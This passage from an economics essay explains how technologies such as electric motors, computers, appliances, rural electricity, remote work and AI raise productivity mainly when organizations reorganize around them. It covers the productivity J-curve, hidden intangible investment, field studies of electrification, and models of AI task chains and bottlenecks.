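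Like the mill owners who installed an electric motor but kept the shafts, the workers had made the new equipment work like the old. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory's windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. The hand-picked staff may explain part of the improvement, but they used the same kind of machines that had produced disappointing results at the old plant.

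A computer system that a company buys only to do its existing work more cheaply can also lead to reorganization. The medical supplier Baxter gave hospitals an electronic ordering system to save its sales staff from writing out purchase orders. The paperwork for each order cost 25 to 35 dollars, and a large hospital could generate 50,000 orders a year. Once the system also gave Baxter data on hospitals' inventories, the company began to design their stockrooms and refill them automatically, so hospitals no longer had to do much of this work themselves. A forecast based on paperwork costs would have missed this change. Baxter's managers believed that the extra sales from the system were worth more than the 10 to 15 million dollars a year it saved.

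Such cases may be unusual, so economists also looked for the pattern in large samples. They compared the output of more than 300 large American firms from 1988 to 1992 with each firm's computers, other capital and labor. Each dollar of computer capital was associated with more than 60 cents of additional output a year, although owning it cost only about 42 cents a year. Firms were either passing up excellent investments or paying for things the researchers had not counted, such as training and redesign.

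The timing of the gains suggests that computers helped firms most when the firms also reorganized. Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared changes in computer capital with changes in productivity at more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the benefits of computers about equaled their costs. Over longer periods, the measured benefits were two to eight times as large. They interpreted the one-year figure as the direct effect of the machines and the larger figures as the effect of machines combined with a changed organization. Their interpretation is plausible, but longer comparisons can also produce larger estimates because errors in yearly data matter less.

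*Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) used a survey that directly measured how about 400 large firms were organized. Firms with more computers gave more authority to individual workers and teams, and employed more skilled people. Finding computers and teams together proves little, because some managers may simply like new ideas and adopt both. A better test is whether firms that combine the two are more productive. Firms in the top half for both computers and decentralization were on average 5 percent more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

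The same technology can lead to different ways of organizing work, even within one company. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane studied a large American bank that began to process digital images of checks instead of paper ones. In the department that handled deposits, computers took over much of the check reading, and the remaining jobs became narrower. In the department that handled exceptions, such as overdrafts and requests to stop a payment, managers combined tasks that different clerks had done separately, and the job came to require more skill.

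Both departments belonged to the same bank and used the same technology, so neither the technology nor the company can explain the difference on its own. The departments did different work. A computer can read the amount on a check by following a rule, while sorting out an overdrawn account takes judgment. The managers' choices also mattered. In their review of studies of banks, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the effects of computers on skills and wages depended on how much firms redesigned work when they invested.

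### Do well-run firms simply buy more computers?

Companies that buy more computers may be more productive because they are better managed. One study of manufacturing plants provides some support for this explanation. Plants that used advanced technology were more productive and paid higher wages, but this was usually true before they adopted the technology.

When Brynjolfsson and Hitt controlled for each firm's lasting characteristics in their earlier data, the estimated effect of computers fell by about half. They attributed the half that disappeared to work practices that change slowly, but a skeptic could just as well attribute it to good management unrelated to computers. They also tried to correct statistically for the possibility that successful firms spend their extra money on computers. This raised the estimates, but they admitted that good tools for such a correction were scarce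 and that causation probably ran in both directions.

Another approach is to study one narrow industry in detail. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007), chose makers of valves, which control the flow of liquids and gases in pipes. The main equipment in these plants is a computer-controlled machine that cuts metal. After visiting five plants, the researchers surveyed the industry and got answers from 212 of about 416 plants. They asked how long each plant's main product took to set up, run and inspect in 1997 and in 2002. They also asked how many machines the product needed, because a newer machine can often do the work of several older ones.

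Plants that moved to better machines got faster. Among plants that reduced the number of machines, the typical reduction was associated with a drop of about a third in setup time and about a fifth in run time. In one plant's records, which covered 331 products, using one fewer machine also saved about 56 minutes of setup, compared with a median setup time of 495 minutes.

The timing data help to answer the objection that good management, rather than the machines, explains the gains. A good plant manager should have improved every stage of production, but automated sensors reduced inspection time without reducing setup or cutting time, and better cutting machines reduced setup and running time but not inspection time. Still, plants chose whether to buy the machines rather than being assigned them at random, and those that bought them may have had the most to gain.

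Faster steps alone would be amplification, but faster setup also changed which products were worth making. The setup time per valve is the time spent preparing the machines divided by the number of valves in the batch. In a hypothetical example, an eight-hour setup adds one minute per valve in a batch of 480 standard valves, but an hour per valve in a batch of eight custom ones. Halving the setup time saves 30 seconds on each standard valve and 30 minutes on each custom one.

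Bartel and colleagues found that valve plants with new equipment shifted toward custom products. These plants also looked for machine operators with more technical and problem-solving skills and adopted new personnel practices to support those skills. Computers were probably not the only cause, since managers said production of standard valves was moving to countries with lower wages. That would have pushed American plants toward custom work anyway, although new machines made the shift cheaper.

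The same machines had almost identical effects on efficiency in Britain, where plants also moved toward custom products, according to *International Differences in the Adoption and Impact of New Information Technologies* (Bartel, Ichniowski and colleagues, 2009). The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to American factories.

At the level of a whole workplace, however, the owner's nationality did matter. Bloom and colleagues used two large datasets to study workplaces in Europe and found that American-owned ones got more productivity from information technology than those owned by other multinationals, particularly in the sectors behind the American productivity surge. Since both groups operated in Europe, differences between American and European markets or regulations cannot easily explain the gap.

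A sharper test came from British workplaces that American multinationals took over, which began to get more productivity from their technology. In an earlier version of the research, Bloom and colleagues compared them with workplaces that looked the same in the data but were taken over by multinationals from other countries. Those workplaces did not improve in the same way, so the takeover itself cannot explain the result. American buyers may still have chosen workplaces with more potential, in ways the data did not record.

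The researchers traced most of the American advantage to "people management", which they define as covering promotions, rewards, hiring and firing (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *For Useful Computers, You Have To Fire People*). Good management does distinguish the firms that gain from computers, as the objection holds, but it seems to do so partly by making the computers more productive. The role of management may also explain why the valve makers looked so similar in the two countries. A machine takes about the same time to cut a piece of metal under any owner, while managers have more influence over how a whole workplace uses the time saved.

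### The productivity J-curve

Statisticians usually record redesign and training as ordinary business costs, which is what produces the productivity J-curve. An invented example shows how.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers who make 10 units each, or 1,000 units a year. In the second year, 10 of them stop making units and design better procedures. Measured output falls to 900 units, and official productivity falls by 10 percent. But the new procedures are worth the 100 units the company gave up, so its true output is still 1,000. In the third year all 100 workers return to production, and the procedures add 50 units, for a total of 1,050. Official productivity rises by almost 17 percent. The extra 50 units came from an asset the company had invested in, just as they might have come from a new machine. Properly measured, total factor productivity did not change in either year, so the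 official figure for productivity growth was too low in the second year and too high in the third.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues named the curve for the shape of this error over time, and researchers have since found a similar dip among manufacturers that adopted AI. The derivation needs only the growth-accounting formula. Let $g_Y$, $g_L$ and $g_K$ be the growth rates of measured output, labor and capital, and let $\ell$ be labor's share of measured output. If capital receives the rest, official TFP growth is

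$g_A = g_Y - \ell g_L - (1-\ell) g_K$

Now add the hidden investment. Let $\eta$ be its share of true output, which is measured output plus hidden investment, and let $g_I$ be its growth rate. True output then grows at $(1-\eta)g_Y + \eta g_I$, a weighted average of the two parts. Labor's share of true output is only $(1-\eta)\ell$, because the same wages are now part of a larger total. The rest goes to capital, both visible and hidden. If the two kinds of capital grow at the same rate, true TFP growth is

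$g_A^* = (1-\eta)g_Y + \eta g_I - (1-\eta)\ell g_L - [1-(1-\eta)\ell]\,g_K$

Most of these terms are the official formula multiplied by $(1-\eta)$. Collecting them leaves

$g_A^* = (1-\eta)g_A + \eta(g_I - g_K)$

Official growth is therefore too low when hidden investment grows faster than the sum of capital growth and official TFP growth, and too high when it grows more slowly. Even large hidden investment does not distort the growth figures if its growth rate equals that sum.

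Invented round numbers for an economy early and late in the adoption of a technology show how far this can mislead:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment as a share of true output | 5% | 10% |
| Growth of hidden investment | 23% | 0% |
| Growth of capital | 3% | 3% |
| Official TFP growth | 1% | 2% |
| True TFP growth | 1.95% | 1.5% |

In the early period, true growth is 0.95 × 1 plus 0.05 × (23 − 3), or 1.95 percent. In the late period, it is 0.9 × 2 plus 0.1 × (0 − 3), or 1.5 percent. Official growth doubles while true growth slows, so an economist relying on official figures would misjudge when the technology helped most.

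### How large the hidden investment was

To apply the formula, Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed to estimate the value of companies' procedures, skills and other intangible capital, which companies do not report. They used stock market values, because if investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of its intangible capital. For research and development, they compared the market value of publicly traded American companies with their assets from 1962 to 2017. A dollar of accumulated research typically went with about two dollars of market value, which suggests about one dollar of unreported intangible capital.

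Including this hidden capital barely changed the productivity figures, because companies had been investing in research at a steady rate for decades. Investment in computer hardware, by contrast, began growing rapidly in the 1990s, and software investment kept growing faster than other investment for most of the following two decades.

With hidden investment in hardware and software included, total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017, mostly because of software. The gap built up over decades and had already reached 11.3 percent by the end of 2004, so the correction to annual growth is much smaller.

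The estimate depends most on how much hidden investment came with each dollar of hardware or software. The researchers had company data on research but no comparable data on computers, so they took this number from earlier studies. One of these found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. They used $10, which implies $9 of hidden investment for every dollar that statisticians recorded. If the true value were $2, each recorded dollar would come with only $1 of hidden investment, and most of the correction would disappear.

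Actual project costs provide a rough check. In a survey cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, companies installing software to run their main business processes spent an average of 20.5 million dollars to get started. Hardware made up less than 4 percent of this, and buying and developing software another 16 percent. The remaining 80 percent, which included consultants to redesign processes and train workers, came to about 4 dollars for every dollar of hardware and software. The full ratio was higher because the survey left out the time of the companies' own employees and managers, but it would have to more than double to reach the main estimate of 9. Hidden investment was clearly large, but perhaps smaller than that estimate.

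The stock market may also value computer-using companies highly for other reasons. Some have little competition and can charge high prices, a possibility the model excludes by assuming perfect competition. Investors can also misjudge what companies are worth, although the original evidence came from 1987 to 1994, before the boom in technology stocks. The premium was larger in decentralized firms, which would make sense if it partly reflected how those firms were organized.

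The formula also assumes that hidden capital grows at the same rate as visible capital, and the calculation holds the ratio of hidden to recorded investment constant for decades. A company installing its first computers in 1975 probably had to redesign different things from one replacing its software in 2015, so the ratio may have changed. If it did, the timing of the J-curve would change.

### The slowdown after 2004

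When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected growth figures for assets that companies build but statisticians do not count, the slowdown after 2004 became larger. Their result does not support the J-curve as an explanation for the slowdown.

| Period | Official TFP growth per year | Growth including hidden investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.20% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.71% |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.49 points |

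The correction raised growth in both periods, but more in the first, so it made the slowdown larger. According to Syverson, an error in the statistics can explain a slowdown only if it changes at the right time and in the right direction. The correction could have made the slowdown smaller if each dollar of software had come with more hidden investment after 2004 than before, but the researchers had no evidence that it did.

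The gap to explain is also very large. If TFP had kept growing as it did from 1995 to 2004, annual American output would have been about 3.5 trillion dollars, or 17 percent, higher by the end of 2017. The slowdown also affected 27 of the 32 advanced economies Syverson examined, so a quirk of American statistics probably does not explain it.

Hidden investment in AI up to 2017 could not have filled this gap. Companies invested an estimated 26 to 39 billion dollars in AI in 2016. To account for that decade's shortfall in output growth, they would have had to make between 2.7 and 4.1 dollars of hidden investment for each of those dollars. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this possible, but only for 2017. AI spending had been several times smaller a few years before, too little to explain a slowdown that began in about 2005.

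Productivity growth surged after a long delay with both electricity and computers, but what followed was different, which complicates any forecast that treats computers as a repeat of electricity. Field found that TFP growth in the American private economy rose slightly after the surge of the 1920s, while after 2004 it fell by three-quarters. Much of the progress of the 1930s came from outside the factory, so the comparison reflects more than the two technologies. Still, it suggests that companies can reorganize around a technology and gain a great deal from it without national productivity growth staying high for more than about a decade.

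People who still expect delayed gains can reply that software had not finished its J-curve. Companies were still adding to their software quickly in 2017, and in 2022 Syverson thought it unclear whether the investment phase had ended. They may be right, but Solow's complaint about Cohen and Zysman applies here too. Anyone who explains slow growth before 1995 by one delay and after 2004 by another needs to specify in advance how long a delay can last.

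## What studies of housework, villages and remote work show

A factory owner could order a new layout and a bank manager could reassign the clerks, but nobody can reorganize a whole society this way. Families make their own decisions, and they may need more money, new skills or other people's cooperation before they can live differently. Researchers have studied such changes in American homes that got electric appliances, in poor villages that got power lines, and among office workers who could work from home.

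### Appliances and housework

In a 1912 interview, Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would make the housewife "rather a domestic engineer than a domestic labourer" and free much of her energy for other fields. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) quotes him and argues that he was largely right. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan had reached a less hopeful conclusion about the first decades of household electricity.

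Electricity and household appliances spread fast. About a quarter of American homes had electricity in 1917 and about four-fifths in 1930. Among 100 Ford workers surveyed in 1929, 98 had an electric iron and 49 a washing machine. But Cowan (1976) pointed out in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* that housewives with these conveniences spent as much time on housework as those without them. In Oregon in 1928, wives in 288 farm families averaged 61 hours of housework a week and wives in 154 town families 63.4, although town homes were much more likely to have electricity. Farm and town life differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak by itself. Stronger evidence comes from a survey of time studies from 1920 to 1970, which found that the hours of housewives without paid jobs stayed about the same throughout, averaging 53 a week.

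Some of the saved time went into meeting higher standards. According to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, Cowan's later summary for general readers, women spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Men had given up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly.

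Housewives also took over work that other people had done. In the 1920s nearly every city neighborhood had a commercial steam laundry, and many families paid a laundress. The home washing machine put both out of business. Shops also stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls once people could drive. By 1974 women were spending about one working day a week on the road and in stores, up from less than two hours in the 1920s.

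This was reorganization, since tasks moved between people and places, but it saved the housewife little time. Laundry went back into the home, where nobody had to pay for the labor. Someone who knew only that machines were getting better might instead have forecast bigger and cheaper commercial laundries.

The United States had about one household servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920, before most families owned a washing machine, so appliances did not cause all of the decline. The shortage of servants may have created demand for machines as much as machines replaced servants. Cowan relied heavily on women's magazines, which depicted an idealized middle-class home, and conceded that she could not prove that standards of cleanliness had risen.

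### Appliances and women's paid work

Cowan's housewives were mostly women without jobs. Greenwood and colleagues wanted to explain why so many married women later took one, and they built a mathematical model of a couple's choice. In the model the man always has a job, the woman does all the housework, and the couple decides whether she will take a job too. In simplified notation, let $T$ be the couple's total time, $\omega$ the hours of one job and $h$ the hours of housework. Their leisure is

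$T - \omega - h$ if she stays at home, and $T - 2\omega - h$ if she takes a job.

The couple cares about the proportion of leisure it loses. Suppose the two of them have 200 hours a week after sleeping and eating, he already has a job, and each job takes 40 hours. With 58 hours of housework, her taking a job cuts their leisure from 102 hours to 62, a loss of 39 percent. With 18 hours of housework, it cuts their leisure from 142 hours to 102, a loss of 28 percent. The job pays the same in both cases, so more couples will find it worth taking once they own the appliances.

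Greenwood and colleagues fed the model the historical fall in appliance prices and the rise in women's pay relative to men's. In the simulation, the share of women in paid work rose by 51 percentage points. Cheaper appliances alone accounted for 28 of these points and the narrower pay gap alone for 10. The other 13 required both changes, because better pay had little effect on women who could not leave the housework.

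The simulation shows that appliances could have caused a rise of this size, but not that they did. Its main version also assigns each technology a fixed number of hours, which rules out much of what Cowan described, such as families using the time they save to wash more shirts. When Greenwood and colleagues let families choose their hours and equipment more freely, appliances still explained slightly more than half of the observed rise.

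Some direct evidence that the machines saved time comes from a federal rural electrification agency, which studied the laundry of 12 farm wives in 1945 and 1946. One of them, a Mrs. Verett, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load by the old method and 4.5 hours to iron it. With electric equipment and a new water heater, washing took her 41 minutes and ironing 1.75 hours. Nobody disputes savings of this kind on a given load, but Cowan argued that the amount of laundry grew.

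The 58 and 18 hours in the example above are estimates of the average household's weekly housework in 1900 and 1975. They seem to contradict Cowan's steady 53 hours, partly because they cover only cooking, laundry and cleaning. They leave out child care, shopping and driving, where Cowan thought much of the saved time had gone. The 18-hour estimate for 1975 also looks low. In another survey that Greenwood and colleagues cite, wives with jobs did 20.2 hours of housework a week in 1976, and wives without jobs did 34.

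Women's employment may also have caused some of the fall in average housework, rather than the reverse, because women who took jobs left some of it undone. In Cowan's summary, women with full-time jobs did about 35 hours of housework a week, instead of 50 to 60. Cowan thought most of them took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances allowed them to do both paid work and housework without ruining their health.

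Electricity reached different parts of the United States at different times, so regional evidence can test these accounts. *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change* (Lewis, 2013) uses the construction of more than 1,000 power plants between 1930 and 1960. A new plant made it cheaper to supply nearby homes, and plants were probably built for reasons that had little to do with whether local women wanted jobs. When homes got electricity, women's employment did not change right away. Their children, especially teenage daughters, were more likely to attend school, and girls who grew up in these homes were more likely to work as adults.

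This largely reconciles the two sides. Cowan was right that the first generation of women with appliances did not leave the home, and Greenwood and colleagues were right that appliances eventually led more women to work outside it. A study that stopped after five years would have found only what Cowan described. Electricity could still bring large early benefits. *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960* (Lewis 2018), a later study of rural counties, found that electrification substantially reduced infant deaths but hardly affected how many children women had.

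Vidart (2024), in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that electricity also created jobs for skilled women, and estimates that this explains a quarter of the rise in women's paid work between 1880 and 1940. Beliefs may have mattered too. In a model by Fernández (2011), in *Cultural Change as Learning*, women are unsure how working will turn out in the long run and learn by watching others. When few women work, there is little to learn from, so change starts slowly and then speeds up. We can't add up the shares from these studies, because they cover different periods and each model leaves out most of what the others include. Still, a woman's decision to work clearly depended on wages, schooling and what other women had done, as well as on household appliances.

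### Electricity in villages

The American studies have to estimate what would have happened without electricity. In Kenya, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) ran an experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*. They used a lottery to set the price of a connection, making it cheap for some families. This let them measure what families would pay and compare similar families with and without power. The sample was 2,289 households without electricity in 150 rural communities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Subsidies on the Demand for Electrification in Rural Kenya*.

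Few families wanted an electricity connection unless it was very cheap, and demand was far lower than policymakers had expected. Those who got one used very little power. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful effects on economic or noneconomic outcomes, which they measured about 18 months after connection, according to IGC's *The social and economic impacts of electrification*.

India offers a much larger test. In *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, Burlig and Preonas (2024) studied a national electrification program that reached more than 400,000 villages. They compared villages just above and just below the eligibility cutoff, which should be alike in most other ways. They also compared changes over time in villages the program had reached with changes in villages it had not. The program clearly expanded access to electricity, but its economic effects were limited after three to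 five years.

A small average effect can hide a larger one, because a village can be part of a program without every home getting power. To allow for this, Burlig and Preonas scaled up their estimates:

effect of full electrification = effect of the program ÷ increase in electrification caused by the program

As a hypothetical example, if the program raised spending by 1 percent and electrification by 20 percentage points, full electrification would raise spending by 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percent. After this correction, the study found that full electrification made small villages worse off once its costs were counted but earned a return of 33 percent in larger villages, a difference that an average across all villages would have hidden.

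American farms gained more from electricity. Fewer than 10 percent had it in 1930, and nearly all did by 1960. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) compares counties that got grid power earlier and later. In the short run, electrification raised farm employment, the farm population and property values, but had little effect on other local businesses. Over the long run, counties with early access grew faster, even for decades after the whole country had power. The benefits exceeded the costs even where few people lived.

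### Why the effects were often small

These results might differ simply because the studies in Kenya and India ended too soon. Eighteen months is a short time to start a business, and a daughter who stays in school because of electric light won't take a job for years.

*10 Years After* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2024) found that connected households in rural Rwanda used about as little electricity in 2022 as in 2013, mostly for lamps and for charging phones. Only 23 percent had an appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, and it was usually a television. Most existing businesses got a connection, but the study found no sign that many new ones had opened. This was almost purely amplification, since people had better light in the evening and could charge a phone at home but otherwise lived much as before.

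The length of the follow-up also doesn't explain why some effects came quickly. Dinkelman (2010) found that women's employment in South Africa rose within five years of a mass program to bring electricity to rural homes. Electricity seems to have freed some women from housework and allowed others to start very small businesses, although migration may have affected the result. *Rural Electrification and Employment in Poor Countries* (2012) found that, even without labor-saving appliances, electricity made women in rural Nicaragua about 23 percent more likely to work outside the home. It had no effect on men. Little changed in Rwanda over ten years, so time alone is evidently not enough.

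Missing complements are a better explanation for Rwanda. Someone with a connection but no money for a sewing machine or refrigerator can't do much with electricity, and a shop needs customers with money to spend. In the United States, by contrast, the government lent money to wire homes as well as to build power lines. *Flip the Switch* reports that the number of electrified farm homes doubled within five years and that the loans raised crop output and productivity. American farmers in the 1930s were poor by later standards, but they could use electricity in a business they already had. The gap between large and small villages in India also fits this explanation, since a bigger village has more customers, though it may also have cost less per household to connect.

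It is easy to blame a missing complement after a technology disappoints, so this explanation is more persuasive when researchers measure the complement, as Masselus and colleagues did by counting appliances. An even better test would randomly assign households to receive an electricity connection, equipment, both or neither.

Electricity may also have been worth less to these households than planners assumed. Even a reliable connection might have mattered little to a family that only wanted three lamps. The low demand in Kenya is evidence for this, but it is not conclusive, because a family that would gain from a connection may be unable to borrow the money for it. The IGC summary adds that red tape and unreliable power could have discouraged buyers.

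The trials and the American historical data also measure somewhat different effects. A newly connected household still has the same roads, employers and markets around it. When power reached whole American counties, employers could respond too. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020) found that between 1910 and 1940 electrification raised the share of machine operators and similar workers in the average county by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.9. A farmer's son could take a factory job because of electricity even if his own home had none. So the Kenyan results are good evidence about subsidizing household connections but much weaker evidence about electrifying an economy.

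### Working from home

Laptops, home internet and video calls were common by the 2010s, so most office workers needed little new equipment to work remotely. Yet Americans worked from home on very few of their paid workdays until the pandemic forced them to.

| Period | Share of paid workdays done at home, United States |
|---|---|
| 2019 | about 5–7% |
| Lockdowns of 2020 | about 60% |
| 2025 | about 25% |
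| July 2026 | about 26% |

The figure for July 2026 comes from WFH Research (2026), a group of economists that surveys thousands of Americans every month. The earlier figures come from the software vendor Archie's summary of the group's results. In FRED's monthly series *Work from Home Rate* (2026), the share stayed between 24.5 and 27.3 percent from November 2025 to March 2026.

*How Many People Work From Home?* (Decker, 2026) compares four surveys, whose estimates of remote work range from 14.3 percent of hours to 29.1 percent of days. The 2019 figure in the table comes from the American Time Use Survey, which relies on interviews, while the later figures come from an online survey that probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with technology. But the Time Use Survey's later figure is 19.8 percent, roughly three or four times its 2019 level, so the jump is real even if a quarter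 of all workdays is too high an estimate.

WFH Research calculates that the lasting increase in remote work equals almost 40 years of growth at the earlier pace. A forecaster extending the trend in 2019 would have predicted today's level for the late 2050s. The trend measured how fast people were switching to remote work one at a time, and it contained almost no information about what they would do if everyone switched at once.

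The reason is that working from home is much less attractive when colleagues are in the office. The person at home misses conversations, can't hear half the meeting and may look less committed to the boss. Suppose that staying home saves a worker an amount $s$ per day in commuting, and that being the only one absent would cost $c$. If a share $x$ of colleagues also work remotely, the cost shrinks to $c(1-x)$, so staying home pays when

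$s > c(1-x)$

If, for illustration, $s$ is $30 and $c$ is $40, a worker whose colleagues are 10 percent remote would save $30 by staying home but lose $36, so the worker goes in. If something sends 60 percent of the colleagues home, the loss drops to $16 and the same worker would rather stay home, even though the software hasn't changed. The new arrangement will hold after the lockdowns end, because each person has a reason to keep it as long as the others do. Ercole's clinic could get stuck with its old appointment system for a similar reason.

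Coordination probably explains only part of the shift to remote work. In 2020 firms also had to buy equipment, rewrite procedures and find out whether their staff would be productive at home, and most of this only had to be done once. Many managers may have learned that remote work was better than they had thought. Software also improved, but too gradually to explain a jump within a few weeks. If remote work had been worse for nearly everyone, its share should have fallen back to its old level once people were free to return.

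The simple formula also predicts that a whole office will end up either at home or at work, but many people do some of each. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, put the share of full-time employees who were fully remote in February 2026 at 11.7 percent (*All Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*, 2026) and the fully on-site share at 64.5 percent. That leaves about 24 percent who split their week. Many others, such as nurses and bricklayers, can't do their work at home. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* suggests how far remote work could reach in 2024–25.

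Offices have adapted to remote work more slowly than workers have, and people still commute to them even though much of the reason for doing so has gone. Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed college-educated Americans for *Remote Work from the Office* and found that about half of days in the office consist entirely of video calls or solitary work. This is mainly because teammates now work in different places, but also because people don't agree on which days to come in.

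Many people can also change their behavior at once without a disaster, as when an employer sets common office days or an organization changes its rules for everybody, which some research communities have done in response to AI. Without such a coordinated change, giving a few people a tool may reveal little about what would happen if everyone had it. An experiment in 2015 that gave video software to randomly chosen employees would probably have found that they kept coming to the office, since their colleagues were still there. That result would have been correct for those employees but badly misleading about 2026. The Kenyan trial may have a similar problem, although the Rwandan households still mostly bought lamps after ten years, even with many neighbors who had power. Low income limited their purchases more than a lack of neighbors with power did.

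## What economic models predict about AI and organizations

Manufacturers took about 40 years to learn what electric motors could do for a factory, and firms have had AI agents for only a few years. Economic models can't substitute for that experience, but they can show when a firm would use AI to work faster within its current organization and when it would do better to reorganize.

### Decisions that depend on each other

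A better decision in one part of a firm can cause problems in another. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and System-Wide Change* (2024), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, treats AI as a tool that improves predictions. A manager who predicts badly is better off doing much the same thing every day, and colleagues can plan around that. With good predictions, the manager acts differently from day to day, and colleagues who depend on those actions have to adjust.

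An invented example shows how much this can matter. A restaurant gets either 80 or 120 guests a night and can't tell which in advance, so it buys food for 100 and schedules staff for 100. AI then predicts the number of guests perfectly, but only the person who buys the food uses the prediction. Suppose the restaurant's loss is

$(20-d)^2 + c\,d^2$

where $d$ is how far the buyer moves the order from 100 toward the true number. The first term is the cost of having the wrong amount of food. The second, weighted by $c$, is the cost of having staff who don't match the food. The loss is smallest when $d = 20/(1+c)$. If $c$ is 3, the buyer should move the order by only 5, and the loss falls from 400 to 300. The prediction is perfect, yet the restaurant gets only a quarter of the possible benefit.

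It has two ways to get the rest. It can isolate the decision, for example by choosing dishes that any number of cooks can finish, which brings $c$ close to zero. Or it can redesign the system so that staff schedules also follow the prediction, which is worthwhile if the new schedules cost less than the remaining loss of 300. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that isolating decisions makes AI easier to adopt but gives up some of the benefits of close cooperation. A firm that coordinates its decisions well can gain more from AI by keeping those decisions connected.

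### Chains of tasks

The order in which people do their work also affects what AI is worth. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, which takes time $t^M$. Alternatively, AI attempts the step while the worker spends time $t^A$ instructing it and checking the result, and they repeat this until the result is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the expected time is $t^A/q$. The firm can also give AI several steps in a row and have the worker check only the last one. Such a chain succeeds only if every step in it does, so its expected time is

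$\frac{t^A_{\text{last}}}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$

In one example, a procedure has two easy steps and two hard ones. An easy step takes 8 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 8.6 minutes (6 ÷ 0.7), because checking each attempt takes 6 minutes and AI succeeds 70 percent of the time. A hard step takes 6 minutes by hand and 11.7 with AI (3.5 ÷ 0.3), because each check takes 3.5 minutes and AI succeeds 30 percent of the time. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the procedure takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both before a single 6-minute check. The two steps then take 12.2 minutes (6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7)) instead of 16, and the whole procedure takes 24.2. A forecaster who counted only the share of steps AI is fairly good at would expect the same result in both cases, since that share is half in each.

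A chain can even include a step that a person would do faster. In another example from the paper, three steps take 35.4 minutes if the firm chooses the best method for each separately. The middle step takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI fails at it 70 percent of the time. A chain of all three takes only 15.6 minutes, because the worker needs about four attempts on average and each attempt takes just the 4 minutes needed to check the final output.

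This result assumes that the worker can tell from the last output that something went wrong two steps earlier, and that a failed attempt does no harm. Those assumptions are reasonable for writing software with good tests, but not for prescribing drugs. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. They note that chains would still be worthwhile if each extra step added some checking time, as long as it added less time than doing the step separately.

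Chains also make the gains from better AI uneven. Suppose a firm has one easy step, at which AI succeeds with probability $\alpha$, and one hard step, at which it succeeds with probability $\alpha^{11}$. In the paper's example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.80 to 0.90 saves about 0.6 minutes, because the firm uses AI only for the easy step. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 saves 3 minutes, because at about 0.92 it becomes worthwhile to chain both steps. Extrapolating from the first improvement would therefore greatly underestimate the gain from the second. The paper likens this to the productivity J-curve, but the resemblance is loose because the firm's costs never rise as AI improves.

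Over a longer period, the firm can also change who does what. In the model a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job requires, and the firm pays it for every hour, including hours of simple work. A professor who wipes the board is paid as a professor while doing it. Splitting the job avoids this waste, but the first worker then has to spend time handing the work over. If the two tasks require skills $c_1$ and $c_2$ and take times $t_1$ and $t_2$, splitting them pays when the handover time $h$ satisfies

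$h < t_2 + \frac{c_2}{c_1}\,t_1$

Splitting becomes more attractive if AI lowers the skill needed for the first task, $c_1$, but less attractive if AI only makes that task quicker, lowering $t_1$. The model therefore does not predict whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how AI changes both $c_1$ and $t_1$.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains by combining lists of the tasks in each occupation with records of which tasks people gave to Anthropic's AI models. Tasks done by AI came in consecutive blocks far more often than chance would produce. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it did the neighboring steps, and workflows used less AI when the steps suited to it were scattered. One weakness is that a language model put the occupational tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes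 that practitioners had ordered. Neighboring steps may still resemble each other in ways the researchers could not measure, so the results support the theory but do not prove it.

### Bottlenecks

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such slow, essential tasks weak links.

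Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put this into a growth model. Its key number is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They assume that it is well below 1, so tasks are poor substitutes. With two tasks and $\sigma = 0.5$, output is

$Y = \frac{1}{1/a + 1/b}$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of each task. In a hypothetical software company, $a$ could be writing code and $b$ finding out what customers need.

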